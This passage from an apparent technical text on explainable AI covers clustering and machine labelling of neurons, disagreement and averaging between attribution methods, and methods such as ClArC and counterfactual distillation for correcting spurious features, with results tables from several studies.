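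Spectral clustering, the technique behind SpRAy, then divides the neurons into as many groups as the user chooses. On questions about state capitals, with 16 groups, only 0.1 per cent of neuron pairs within a group had entirely opposite effects on the output. Applying a standard clustering method to the two profiles joined end to end gave 14.4 per cent. However, the groups are not sharply separated. Their silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is high for distinct clusters, was 0.07 with 16 groups and 0.19 with 64.

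### Labels written and scored by language models

To label a group, one language model receives the prompts with the highest-scoring tokens marked and writes a description. Another model receives the description and the unmarked prompts and predicts the token scores. The label's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual token scores, where 1 is perfect. The output contributions get a separate label in a similar way. The program generates 20 candidates for each label and keeps the best.

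Arora and colleagues tested this on eight groups that people had assembled for the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They also asked an expert to label the groups. The table gives the scores for four of the groups and the average for all eight.

| Group | Input label, expert | Input label, model | Output label, expert | Output label, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.95 |
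| Texas | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Say Austin | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| State | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.48 | 0.81 |
| Average of all eight | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.81 |

The model's labels were about as good as the expert's for inputs and better for outputs. But the model's scores are the best of 20 attempts. If 20 equally good labels had scores that varied by chance with a standard deviation of 0.1, the best would beat the average by about 0.19. The scoring also seems to use the prompts from which the labels were written, so labels that fit those prompts closely score higher. And the language model that makes the predictions may do so more accurately from another model's wording than from a person's.

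They then ran the whole procedure on the capitals questions with 64 groups and tested the groups by switching them off. For Dallas, the model normally answers "Austin" with a probability of 96.5 per cent. With the group labelled "capital city first token" switched off, it answered "Texas" with a probability of 93.4 per cent. With the group "Dallas Texas" switched off, the probability of "Austin" fell to 52.7 per cent and that of "Oklahoma" rose to 22.1 per cent. Switching off most of the other groups made little difference. These results agree with the earlier finding that the model retrieves the state and then its capital, and no one had to group or name neurons by hand to get them.

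### What a high label score leaves open

A label can predict the scores well without correctly describing what a group responds to. The capitals prompts are all questions that end with the city's name. A group that responds to cities and a group that responds to the last word before a question mark would have the same input attributions on every prompt. The labels "names of cities" and "end of the question" would score equally well, although they predict different behaviour on other text. Prompts with a different structure would show which label is right.

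The same group of neurons can also be described in different ways. One group is labeled "not[factual city answers]" in the results for Dallas and "not[Phoenix Arizona]" in the full list of descriptions. Both labels mean that the group suppresses certain answers, but they would give a reader quite different ideas of which ones.

A label describes attributions, and changing the model can have a different effect from the one the label suggests. Arora and colleagues applied *ADAG* to a prompt that sometimes leads Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to give harmful medical advice, along with about 150 variants of it. They divided the neurons into 20 groups and multiplied one group's activations at a time by 0 or 2. When the activations were left unchanged, another language model judged 28 per cent of 50 responses harmful. The researchers who discovered the prompt had reported 5.5 per cent with a different judge,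 so the comparisons between settings are more informative than the percentages.

Two groups behaved as expected from their attributions. One, labelled a redirection towards safety, had higher attributions on variants that produced less harmful advice. Switching it off raised the share of harmful responses to 88 per cent, though about a fifth of the responses were then incoherent. The other had higher attributions on the more harmful variants, and doubling it raised the share of harmful responses to 90 per cent.

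Switching off three other reported groups of neurons had the opposite effect to the one their attributions suggested. The group "medication safety deflection" also had higher attributions on the less harmful variants, so one would expect more harmful advice without it, but switching it off reduced the harmful responses to zero. Switching off a group labelled as framing unsafe advice doubled the share of harmful responses to 56 per cent. The harmful responses also disappeared without a group labelled "urgent medication reminders", which on closer examination seemed to be responsible for following instructions in general. An engineer who used the labels to choose which neurons to switch off would have made the model's advice worse in at least one of these cases.

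## Combining several attributions into one

Clusters and labels usually summarise attributions from one method, so that method's faults affect them too. An alternative is to explain the same prediction with several methods and combine the results. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and most had seen the methods disagree.

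### Measuring disagreement

Nearly all the data scientists thought the sizes of scores from different methods could not be compared. They looked instead at which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign. Krishna and colleagues turned these criteria into six measures. The example in the table compares the scores (5, −3, 2, 1) and (4, 1, 3, −2) for four features, ranked by absolute value, with k = 3.

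| Measure | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of the top k features that both attributions have in common | 0.67 |
| Rank agreement | Share that also have the same position | 0.33 |
| Sign agreement | Share in common that also have the same sign | 0.67 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share with the same position and sign | 0.33 |
| Rank correlation | Spearman correlation between the two rankings | 0.40 |
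| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of feature pairs in the same order | 0.67 |

Some agreement occurs by chance. With seven features and k = 5, two random rankings have an average feature agreement of 5/7 (0.71) but an average rank agreement of only 1/7 (0.14).

Krishna and colleagues compared LIME, KernelSHAP (which estimates Shapley values), the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, gradient times input and integrated gradients. They used enough samples for the scores to stabilize, so sampling noise explains little of the disagreement between methods. For a network trained on COMPAS, a seven-feature dataset of criminal defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation for several defendants. For a news classifier, most pairs had a rank agreement below 0.1 on the top 11 words. On photographs, the rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP over large regions, but 0.001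 between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad over single pixels.

On the tabular data, the plain gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed strongly with integrated gradients, but the two pairs disagreed with each other. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad measure sensitivity, while the other two measure contributions. Much of the disagreement therefore comes from this difference, and neither pair is necessarily wrong.

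In a separate study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people from universities and companies pairs of attributions for the COMPAS network and asked which they would rely on when the two differed. Participants chose KernelSHAP in 67 per cent of disagreements and gradient times input in 7 per cent. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned a method's theory or publication date, and another third concerned how well the scores matched their intuition. One participant noticed that gradient times input treated only age and race as important. Intuition is a poor guide here, because someone who dismissed such a result as implausible might miss a real fault in the model.

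Of the 14 participants who had met such conflicts in their own work, only two suggested measuring which explanation was more faithful.

### Averages and combined rankings

Attributions need a common scale before they can be averaged. *Aggregating explanation methods for stable and robust explainability* (Rieger and Hansen, 2019) divides each heatmap by the sum of its scores and then takes the mean at every pixel. This works for positive scores, but it would turn (1, −0.9) into (10, −9), because the sum is only 0.1. Dividing by the square root of the sum of squares gives a more sensible (0.74, −0.67). Either way, the scores no longer add up to the change in the output, so they lose completeness.

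Rank aggregation avoids the problem of scale by using only the order of the features. Suppose two methods rank four features A, B, C, D and a third ranks them B, C, D, A. The Borda count gives 3 points for first place, 2 for second, 1 for third and none for last, so B wins with 7 points and A gets 6. Condorcet voting compares features in pairs, and A wins because two of the three methods rank it above every other feature. Under both rules, a feature that narrowly comes first counts as much as one that dominates the prediction.

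### When averaging reduces the error

Rieger and Hansen justify averaging by supposing that a true attribution t exists. Let a₁, …, a_J be the attributions from J methods, and m their mean. Each method's error is

a_j − t = (a_j − m) + (m − t).

Squaring both sides gives ‖a_j − m‖² + ‖m − t‖² + 2(a_j − m)·(m − t). When these are averaged over the methods, the last term disappears, because the differences from the mean add up to zero. Rearranging gives

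‖m − t‖² = average of ‖a_j − t‖² − average of ‖a_j − m‖².

The squared error of the mean is therefore the average squared error minus the average squared spread around the mean. Here are two cases where the true attribution is (1, 0):

| Attributions | Mean | Average squared error | Average squared spread | Squared error of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.4) and (1.2, −0.4) | (1, 0) | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
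| (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.52 | 0.02 | 0.50 |

In the first case, the errors are opposite and cancel completely. In the second case, both methods attribute too little to the first feature and too much to the second, so averaging barely helps. The attribution (0.6, 0.4) alone has a squared error of 0.32, lower than the mean's 0.50. The identity guarantees only that the mean's error is no larger than the methods' average error, not that it is as low as the best method's.

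Averaging more methods doesn't remove the errors they share. Suppose each of J methods has an error with mean zero and expected squared error e, and the errors of any two have correlation ρ. The expected squared error of the averaged attribution is then e·(ρ + (1 − ρ)/J). With five methods, this is 0.2e if the errors are uncorrelated but 0.84e if their correlation is 0.8.

A user can see the spread but not the error. *XALIGN* (2026), which presents a visual tool for comparing explanations, treats agreement between methods as a practical indicator of robustness. In the table, however, the methods that nearly agree have the larger error. The tool also shows where methods contradict each other, which is probably more useful because it gives an analyst specific cases to investigate.

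### Is there one true attribution?

The identity holds for any t, but a smaller error is useful only if t is what the user wants to know. In the earlier example of min(x1, x2), integrated gradients gave (1, 0) and the Shapley value gave (0.5, 0.5), each correct by its own definition. Their average, (0.75, 0.25), is complete, but it does not estimate some further quantity that both methods approximate.

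Averaging a sensitivity with a contribution makes even less sense. In the grocery example, it would mean averaging the price of saffron per gram with the amount the shopper spent on it. Elangovan and Ting partly accept that methods that measure different things can be expected to disagree, which is a good reason to report their results separately.

Averaging attributions is easier to justify when their errors are random. *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning* (2023) points out that two runs of a sampling method can differ if they use too few samples. The runs estimate the same quantity, so their average is a better estimate. But different methods often share errors. Guided backpropagation and LRP's positive-only rule both tend to ignore a network's later layers, so averaging their heatmaps would not recover the missing information.

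Some researchers try to remove the causes of disagreement instead. *GRANITE* (2026) traces disagreement to how methods handle interactions and correlations between features, and divides the data into regions where these matter less. For example, if a model outputs x1 for smokers and −x1 for everyone else, splitting the data by smoking leaves a simple effect in each group. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) adds agreement between explanation methods to a model's training objective. This changes the model, so the approach cannot explain a model already in use, and the methods may still agree on a wrong attribution.

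### Tests of averaged heatmaps

Rieger and Hansen averaged heatmaps from the plain gradient, guided backpropagation, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM and integrated gradients. They compared the results in a deletion test that replaced whole segments of each photograph, with higher scores being better.

| Network | Best single method | Plain average | Average adjusted for disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 78.7 (Grad-CAM) | 79.9 | 80.4 |
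| ResNet-101 | 77.8 (Grad-CAM) | 81.1 | 81.2 |
| ResNet-50 | 80.9 (guided backpropagation) | 80.9 | 81.0 |
| VGG-19 | 86.1 (Grad-CAM) | 86.6 | 86.7 |
| Xception | 75.0 (SmoothGrad) | 76.7 | 76.7 |

The best single method varied between networks, but someone using the average would not have needed to know which it was. However, as in other deletion tests over regions, smoother heatmaps may have an advantage, and the scores don't measure whether a heatmap distinguishes between classes.

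The adjusted average divides each pixel's mean by the standard deviation across methods plus a constant, so pixels on which the methods disagree count for less. Rieger and Hansen set the constant at ten times the typical standard deviation. A pixel with twice the typical disagreement therefore scores only about 8 per cent lower than a typical pixel with the same mean, which explains why the two averages perform similarly.

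They also tested whether averaging protects against deliberate manipulation. An attacker altered 100 photographs imperceptibly so that their heatmaps would resemble those of other images. The correlation with the target heatmap rose by between 0.74 and 0.82 for single methods, but by 0.54 for an average of three. The test was fair in that the attacker knew which methods were in the average. However, the attack on the average changed the photographs less than half as much as the attacks on single methods, measured by squared error, so a weaker attack may explain part of the difference.

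### Rankings weighted by quality

Chatterjee, Colombo and Raimundo (2025), in *Multi-criteria Rank-based Aggregation for Explainable AI*, combined feature rankings from LIME, SHAP and Anchor, a method that finds a rule under which the prediction rarely changes. They scored each explanation for complexity, stability and faithfulness, and used these scores to set the weight of its ranking. A feature that a method ranked r-th received that method's weight divided by r².

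The table gives average positions among the four explanations for ten loan applicants in a German dataset, where 1 is best.

| Explanation | Complexity | Stability | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined ranking | 1.6 | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| Anchor | 1.7 | 3.9 | 2.5 |
| LIME | 3.3 | 2.5 | 3.4 |
| SHAP | 3.4 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

Chatterjee and colleagues mainly wanted the combined ranking not to come last on any measure, and here it does not. On another credit dataset, one version was the least faithful of the four. Differences in faithfulness were rarely statistically significant, as expected with five or ten cases per dataset.

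The combined ranking's clearest advantage was in complexity, but complexity is calculated only from the set of ranks. For example, every ranking of three features without ties uses the ranks 1, 2 and 3, so all such rankings get the same score. The measure can therefore distinguish explanations only by their ties. Complexity scores also provide most of the evidence for preferring the weighted sum to Condorcet voting.

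### Averaging across models

In *Beyond single-model XAI*, Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) averaged attributions from three models trained on the same data: a neural network, a random forest and a k-nearest-neighbours classifier, which assigns a case to the most common class among similar cases. Each model had its own attribution method; the network's was DeepLIFT. Before averaging, they scaled the attributions to the same length and, if one model predicted the opposite class, reversed the signs of its scores.

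To measure robustness, they altered each case slightly and calculated the rank correlation between the old and new attributions. On all five datasets, the average was less robust than the best of the three attributions and more robust than the worst. On census data, for instance, it scored 75 per cent, and the three models' attributions scored 61, 89 and 85. They also note that scores of v, v and −2v average to zero, although the feature is important to every model.

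Vascotto and colleagues left out LIME and SHAP because they considered them too unstable. On the neural networks, SHAP's robustness was 9 to 36 per cent, compared with 79 to 98 per cent for DeepLIFT. Yet SHAP was consistently the most stable method when Chatterjee and colleagues altered the data used to set up the explainer instead of the case being explained. A weight based on stability can therefore favour or penalise the same method, depending on how stability is defined.

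An average of attributions across models does not describe any one of the models. Suppose x1 and x2 are always equal in the data, and one model outputs x1 while another outputs x2. Their attributions at (1, 1) are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the average is (0.5, 0.5), although neither model uses both features. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) studies this kind of disagreement between the attributions of models whose predictions agree.

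The average would be correct for a system that outputs the mean of the two models, because integrated gradients and similar methods are linear. This reasoning does not apply to the three-model average, which mixes different attribution methods and rescales each result. Such an average may suggest which features are generally useful for the task, but an auditor needs the attribution for the model in use.

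### MetaExplainer

*MetaExplainer* (Chari, Seneviratne and colleagues, 2025), the question-answering system mentioned earlier, combines explanations in words rather than numbers. It uses language models to choose the type of explanation a question needs and to summarise the output. The type determines the explainer, such as SHAP for a question about why one outcome is more likely than another, or a rule-finding method for a question about the model's reasons. Because the system mostly chooses between explainers, it does not resolve conflicts between methods that answer the same question.

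Chari and colleagues tested the system on a diabetes dataset of 768 women, using logistic regression, a model simple enough for a specialist to read its weights directly. In a test of 53 questions, the language model recognised none of the five requests for a contrast between outcomes and only one of the 14 requests for similar cases. The 70 per cent faithfulness reported in the abstract is for SHAP's scores. The written summaries scored 25 per cent for faithfulness to their source material.

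One example question concerned a 55-year-old man with a body mass index (BMI) of 18. The answer reported that no records matched and gave averages for the data instead. It also listed a rule that predicts no diabetes for a BMI up to 32.25, but did not mention that the rule applied to him.

Twenty students and researchers rated the explanations. At least 90 per cent were neutral or positive about each type of explanation, but only a third were neutral or positive about using the system for decisions. The study did not measure whether the explanations helped anyone predict the model's behaviour or find its mistakes.

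## Using meta-explanations to correct a model

A cluster of heatmaps can reveal which images share a suspicious feature, which is enough to start correcting the model. A developer first checks that the feature affects predictions and marks the images that contain it. The developer then finds out how the network represents the feature and changes the model or its training data. Finally, the developer tests the new model on images where the feature no longer predicts the label.

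The first check is fairly easy, because adding a feature to an image is usually simpler than removing it. In *Towards explainable classifiers using the counterfactual approach*, Mikołajczyk, Grochowski and Kwasigroch (2020) trained a network to classify skin lesions as benign or malignant. They clustered its heatmaps together with the images, so that a ruler and an unusual patch of skin in the same place would be less likely to share a cluster. One cluster contained images with black frames. When the researchers added such frames to images, 22 per cent of the frames changed the prediction from benign to malignant. This test is much better evidence than the cluster, because the heatmaps came from deep Taylor decomposition, which is largely insensitive to a network's later layers.

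### Adding a feature or projecting it out

Anders and colleagues developed Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC) to repair the faults they had found with SpRAy. The user divides the images of one class into those with and those without the spurious feature, then trains a linear classifier on the two sets to get the feature's concept activation vector v in a chosen layer. Both sets come from the same class because comparing tagged horses with untagged cars would give a direction that partly represents horses.

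ClArC then replaces an image's activations a with

a′ = a − (a·v)v + (z·v)v,

where v has length 1 and z is a reference point. The formula removes whatever a contains along v and substitutes the amount that z contains. Suppose a is (3, 4), v is (0, 1) and z, the mean of the clean images, is (2, 1). Then a·v is 4 and z·v is 1, so a′ = (3, 4) − (0, 4) + (0, 1) = (3, 1). The first activation is unchanged, and the second now has the value of an average clean image.

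The projecting form, P-ClArC, uses the clean mean as z, inserts this step into the network as an extra layer, and needs no retraining. The adding form, A-ClArC, uses the mean of the images that contain the feature. If that mean is (2, 5), the activations (3, 4) become (3, 5). The program does this to a random share of the images from every class while training continues, so the feature stops predicting any one class and the later layers learn to ignore it. The earlier layers stay fixed because the network could otherwise start to represent the feature in a different direction. For a simple feature such as a watermark, the user can paste it into the images instead.

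When every coloured digit image had the misleading colour, some of the original networks were right only about 10 per cent of the time. After repair with A-ClArC, they were nearly as accurate on these images as on ordinary ones. On ImageNet images with the pasted jigsaw pattern, A-ClArC brought accuracy back to about 50 per cent, while the same amount of ordinary training did not.

P-ClArC is faster, but Anders and colleagues stress that it only suppresses a feature. If a model recognised some horses by the source tag alone, suppressing the tag would not train it to recognise them by their appearance.

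### When valid and spurious features share a direction

Projection removes everything along v, including any part of a valid feature that lies in that direction. Suppose a horse's shape changes the activations by (0.6, 0.8) and the source tag changes them by (0, 1). Projecting out (0, 1) removes the tag's effect but reduces the shape's effect to (0.6, 0), which is 40 per cent smaller. If the shape's direction were also (0, 1), its effect would disappear.

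Anders and colleagues encountered this problem with the class "stole". Every image with rounded corners showed the same person in the same blue stole, so no classifier could separate the corners from the garment. Projection in a late layer mainly reduced the relevance of the stole, while the relevance of the corners increased.

They had similar trouble with a network that classified faces as male or female and used shirt collars as a sign of a man. They estimated the collar direction from photographs of men, and it also picked up uncovered ears. The direction transferred poorly to women, where it responded to a pearl necklace as if it were a collar. Projection in the late layer corrected 3.1 per cent of the women whom the network had misclassified, but introduced errors for 0.9 per cent of those it had classified correctly. Overall accuracy fell because the network had already classified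 94 per cent of all faces correctly, so the new errors outnumbered the corrections.

### Pattern-based directions

A classifier's weights may not point in the direction in which the feature changes the activations. For example, suppose two clean images have activations (0, 0) and (1, 1), and adding a tag changes them to (1, 0) and (2, 1). The tag's direction is (1, 0). But the classifier separates the images best by subtracting the second activation from the first, which gives 0 for clean images and 1 for tagged ones, so its weights point along (1, −1). Removing the component along that direction leaves (1, 1) unchanged and changes its tagged version from (2, 1) to (1.5, 1.5). A later unit that adds the two activations gets 2 for the clean image and 3 for the tagged one, as it did before the repair.

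Pahde and colleagues proposed a pattern-based direction instead:

v = cov(a, q) / var(q),

where q is 1 if the image contains the feature and 0 if it does not. With such labels, the formula equals the mean activations of the images with the feature minus the mean of those without it. In the example, this is (1.5, 0.5) − (0.5, 0.5) = (1, 0), and projecting along it turns both (1, 1) and (2, 1) into (0.5, 1). In Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, pattern-based directions usually worked better than classifier weights. They would not have solved the problem with the stole, however, because a difference in means includes everything that distinguishes the two sets of images.

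### Penalties on sensitivity and on attributions

Right Reason ClArC (RR-ClArC), which Dreyer and colleagues introduced in 2024, leaves the activations alone and retrains the model with an additional penalty:

loss = classification error + λ · (∇h(a)·v)².

Here h is the part of the network after the chosen layer, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The bracketed term is the model's sensitivity to the concept. If the gradient is (2, 3) and v is (0, 1), the sensitivity is 3 and the penalty is 9λ. Training can lower the penalty by reducing the gradient's second component without changing the first. The user can also limit the penalty to certain classes, whereas projection affects all of them.

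Because the penalty uses a gradient, it misses a feature's contribution wherever the logit has saturated. A penalty on a single logit has another loophole, because the softmax depends only on the differences between logits. If t is the strength of the tag and the logits of two classes are 3t and t, subtracting 3t from both gives 0 and −2t. The first logit no longer depends on the tag, but the probabilities are unchanged. RR-ClArC can close this loophole by summing the logits with random signs before taking the gradient.

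In 2017, Ross and colleagues proposed an earlier penalty on input attributions. The user marks the parts of each image that should not matter, and training penalises large attribution scores there. This works well for a source tag in a corner and requires no direction, but it is much less useful when the valid and spurious features occupy the same pixels, as cell structure and a colour cast do in a microscope image. Anders and colleagues also warn that people can alter a model to produce almost any attribution map without changing its predictions, so a low penalty does not guarantee that the model ignores the marked region.

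### Counterfactual knowledge distillation

All the ClArC methods need labels that show which images contain the spurious feature. Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) does without them, and without heatmaps or clusters. It uses counterfactuals, which are images altered just enough to change the model's prediction:

1. An image generator produces counterfactuals for each image.
2. A teacher, such as a human expert, decides whether the correct label has changed too.
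3. If it has not, the program adds the altered image to the training data with its original label.
4. The model trains on the enlarged dataset.

For example, a model might change its prediction from "not smiling" to "smiling" when the generator makes a watermark bolder. The teacher still sees an unsmiling face, so CFKD adds the image to the training data with the label "not smiling". The model learned to rely on the watermark because the original data contained few unsmiling faces with a bold watermark. CFKD can work even if the data contained none, whereas ClArC needs at least one class that has images both with and without the bold watermark. However, CFKD requires someone to train a generator and judge several altered versions of every image.

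### A comparison with few minority images

Delzer and Bender tested these methods on five datasets, each with one known spurious feature.

| Dataset | Task | Spurious feature |
|---|---|---|
| Squares | Is the small square dark or bright? | Brightness of the background |
| CelebA Smiling | Is the person smiling? | Opacity of a watermark |
| CelebA Blond | Is the person blond? | Gender |
| Camelyon17 | Does the tissue contain breast cancer metastases? | Colour cast, which differs between two hospitals |
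| Follicles | Is the ovarian follicle at an early or a later stage? | Size of the follicle |

Each of the first four datasets has two versions, both with 800 training images and 200 validation images for choosing settings. In the symmetric version, 98 per cent of one class has the spurious feature and 98 per cent of the other lacks it, so there are two minority groups, each with 8 training images and 2 validation images. In the asymmetric version, half of one class and 2 per cent of the other have the feature, so there is one minority group of the same size. Follicles has 1,507 images and a milder, natural imbalance.

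They trained one ResNet-18, a small residual network, on each of the nine versions and applied every correction method to each network. They also tested two methods that use no explanations. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) retrains the last layer on equal numbers of images from every group, where a group is all images that share a class and a value of the spurious feature. Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) retrains the whole network and gives more weight to groups with high error.

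Ordinary accuracy would hide the fault. On symmetric Squares, the uncorrected network was right on 97.5 per cent of the validation images, but on only 1.8 per cent of the test images in its worst group. The table therefore gives the mean of the four group accuracies, in per cent. All methods except CFKD had the true group labels.

| Dataset | Uncorrected | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | DFR |
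|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | 94.5 | 79.6 | 78.6 | 61.3 | 52.1 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | 91.5 | 92.4 | 85.2 | 77.1 | 73.9 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 | 79.6 | 68.7 | 65.9 | 56.3 | 57.5 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 | 86.6 | 80.5 | 65.6 | 64.0 | 58.2 |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 | 79.1 | 74.5 | 74.4 | 73.0 | 73.1 |
| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 | 87.2 | 78.6 | 77.1 | 77.2 | 76.9 |
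| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 | 78.7 | 81.3 | 72.1 | 72.6 | 63.2 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 | 75.4 | 75.1 | 81.5 | 81.0 | 81.8 |
| Follicles | 72.5 | 83.9 | 79.8 | 76.6 | 79.2 | 82.7 |

CFKD had the highest score in six of the nine rows and was the only method that helped much on asymmetric Blond. But on asymmetric Camelyon17 it did not raise the average, and worst-group accuracy fell from 42.1 to 36.2 per cent, while Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy to 75.6 per cent. Delzer and Bender inspected the altered tissue images but could not find the cause, partly because judging such images takes expertise in pathology.

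The comparison favours CFKD in some respects. Its teacher was a network trained on balanced data, so CFKD indirectly benefited from many more minority images than the other methods had. Bender was also the first author of the paper that introduced CFKD.

DFR was at a disadvantage because it reused training images, in most cases only 32 of them, whereas its developers recommend retraining on images that the network has not seen. The network usually classified all of these correctly already, so there was little error to learn from. On Follicles, where DFR had 93 images per group, it came second. Each dataset version had only one original network, so differences of a few points may also be due to chance.

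### Labels from SpRAy

In practice, nobody has the true group labels, so Delzer and Bender repeated the experiment with labels from SpRAy. They could not get usable labels for four of the nine dataset versions: asymmetric Smiling, both versions of Blond and symmetric Camelyon17. For the other five, the table shows the average group accuracy with true labels and then with SpRAy labels.

| Dataset | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC |
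|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 52.1 / 52.1 | 61.3 / 64.2 | 78.6 / 76.1 | 79.6 / 86.8 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 73.9 / 68.8 | 77.1 / 76.8 | 85.2 / 76.2 | 92.4 / 90.4 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 57.5 / 54.0 | 56.3 / 59.6 | 65.9 / 64.6 | 68.7 / 57.0 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 81.8 / 77.5 | 81.0 / 77.0 | 81.5 / 76.5 | 75.1 / 75.8 |
| Follicles | 82.7 / 76.1 | 79.2 / 73.5 | 76.6 / 78.3 | 79.8 / 68.8 |

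SpRAy's labels were almost perfect on Squares, where the spurious feature is simple. On symmetric Smiling, only 20 per cent of the 30 images it put in one minority group belonged there. This is surprising, since SpRAy's original success was finding a source tag. But that tag was either present or absent, whereas every face here had a watermark and only its opacity varied. The minority groups were also very small.

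On the other datasets, SpRAy sometimes grouped the images by a different feature. In Camelyon17, it picked out a few images with a black bar across them, all from one class. In Blond, it grouped faces by background colour instead of gender. These may well be spurious features that the networks had learned. If so, SpRAy missed the planted fault but found another. Delzer and Bender had no labels with which to test this.

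Even the usable labels took a lot of manual work. Automatic clustering almost never produced good groups, so Delzer and Bender plotted the heatmaps in two dimensions, tried many settings and drew the boundaries by hand. They knew which feature they were looking for, and a developer who did not would probably do worse.

### Choosing settings with two images

For P-ClArC and RR-ClArC, Delzer and Bender tried many combinations of settings and kept the one with the highest average group accuracy on the validation images. When a minority group has only two validation images, its measured accuracy can only be 0, 50 or 100 per cent. Suppose 20 settings each produce a model that correctly classifies 30 per cent of images from that group. Each model has a 9 per cent chance of getting both validation images right, so if the results were independent, there would be an 85 per cent chance that at least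 one model scored 100 per cent. The real results are less independent because the settings share the same original network, but the best validation score is still likely to be partly luck.

On asymmetric Blond, P-ClArC scored best on the validation images when applied after the first layer, although the sixth layer gave the best test result. Choosing by validation score was even less reliable when some labels were wrong. With SpRAy labels on symmetric Smiling, one of the 20 RR-ClArC models with the highest validation scores did about as well on the test images as the best model trained with true labels. Delzer and Bender had no reliable way to identify it, and they chose a much worse model using validation images, some of which were mislabelled.

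This also explains why SpRAy labels sometimes appeared to beat true labels. On symmetric Squares, the two sets of labels were nearly identical, yet RR-ClArC scored 7.2 points higher with the SpRAy labels. DFR and Group DRO have fewer settings to tune, so luck in tuning affects them less.

### Does a corrected heatmap prove a corrected model?

Anders and colleagues compared heatmaps before and after each repair, and counted lower relevance on the spurious feature as a sign of success. For garbage trucks, A-ClArC consistently reduced the relevance of the watermark, but accuracy on images with the watermark was already high and changed little.

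With P-ClArC, the heatmap improves partly by construction. The projected activations do not change when the activations a change along the estimated direction v, so no gradient passes back in that direction. If a tag changes the activations by (1, 1) and v is estimated as (0, 1), the heatmap loses the relevance that flowed through the second activation, but the tag still influences the logit through the first.

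Another of their tests has a similar weakness. In a dataset of skin lesions, coloured plasters appear only beside benign moles. Adding the plaster direction to a late layer's activations lowered the average probability of the correct class from 0.97 to 0.11, and P-ClArC restored it to 0.96. But P-ClArC projects the activations a and a + cv to the same point for any number c, so it would undo the addition of any direction v, even a meaningless one. The result shows that the projection did little damage to these predictions, but it doesn't show that the projection removed the influence of real plasters. Anders and colleagues recognised that they also had to check what the direction represented, and used further heatmaps to do so.

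Changing the images is a better test. When Anders and colleagues coloured the digits' pixels, P-ClArC improved accuracy if it used the estimated direction but sharply reduced it if it used a random one. Delzer and Bender's balanced test sets are better still, because they contain many real examples of the rare combinations. But such a set tests only the feature that someone chose to balance. For example, a network that no longer relied on the hospitals' colour cast could pass the Camelyon17 test and still associate black bars with one of the classes.
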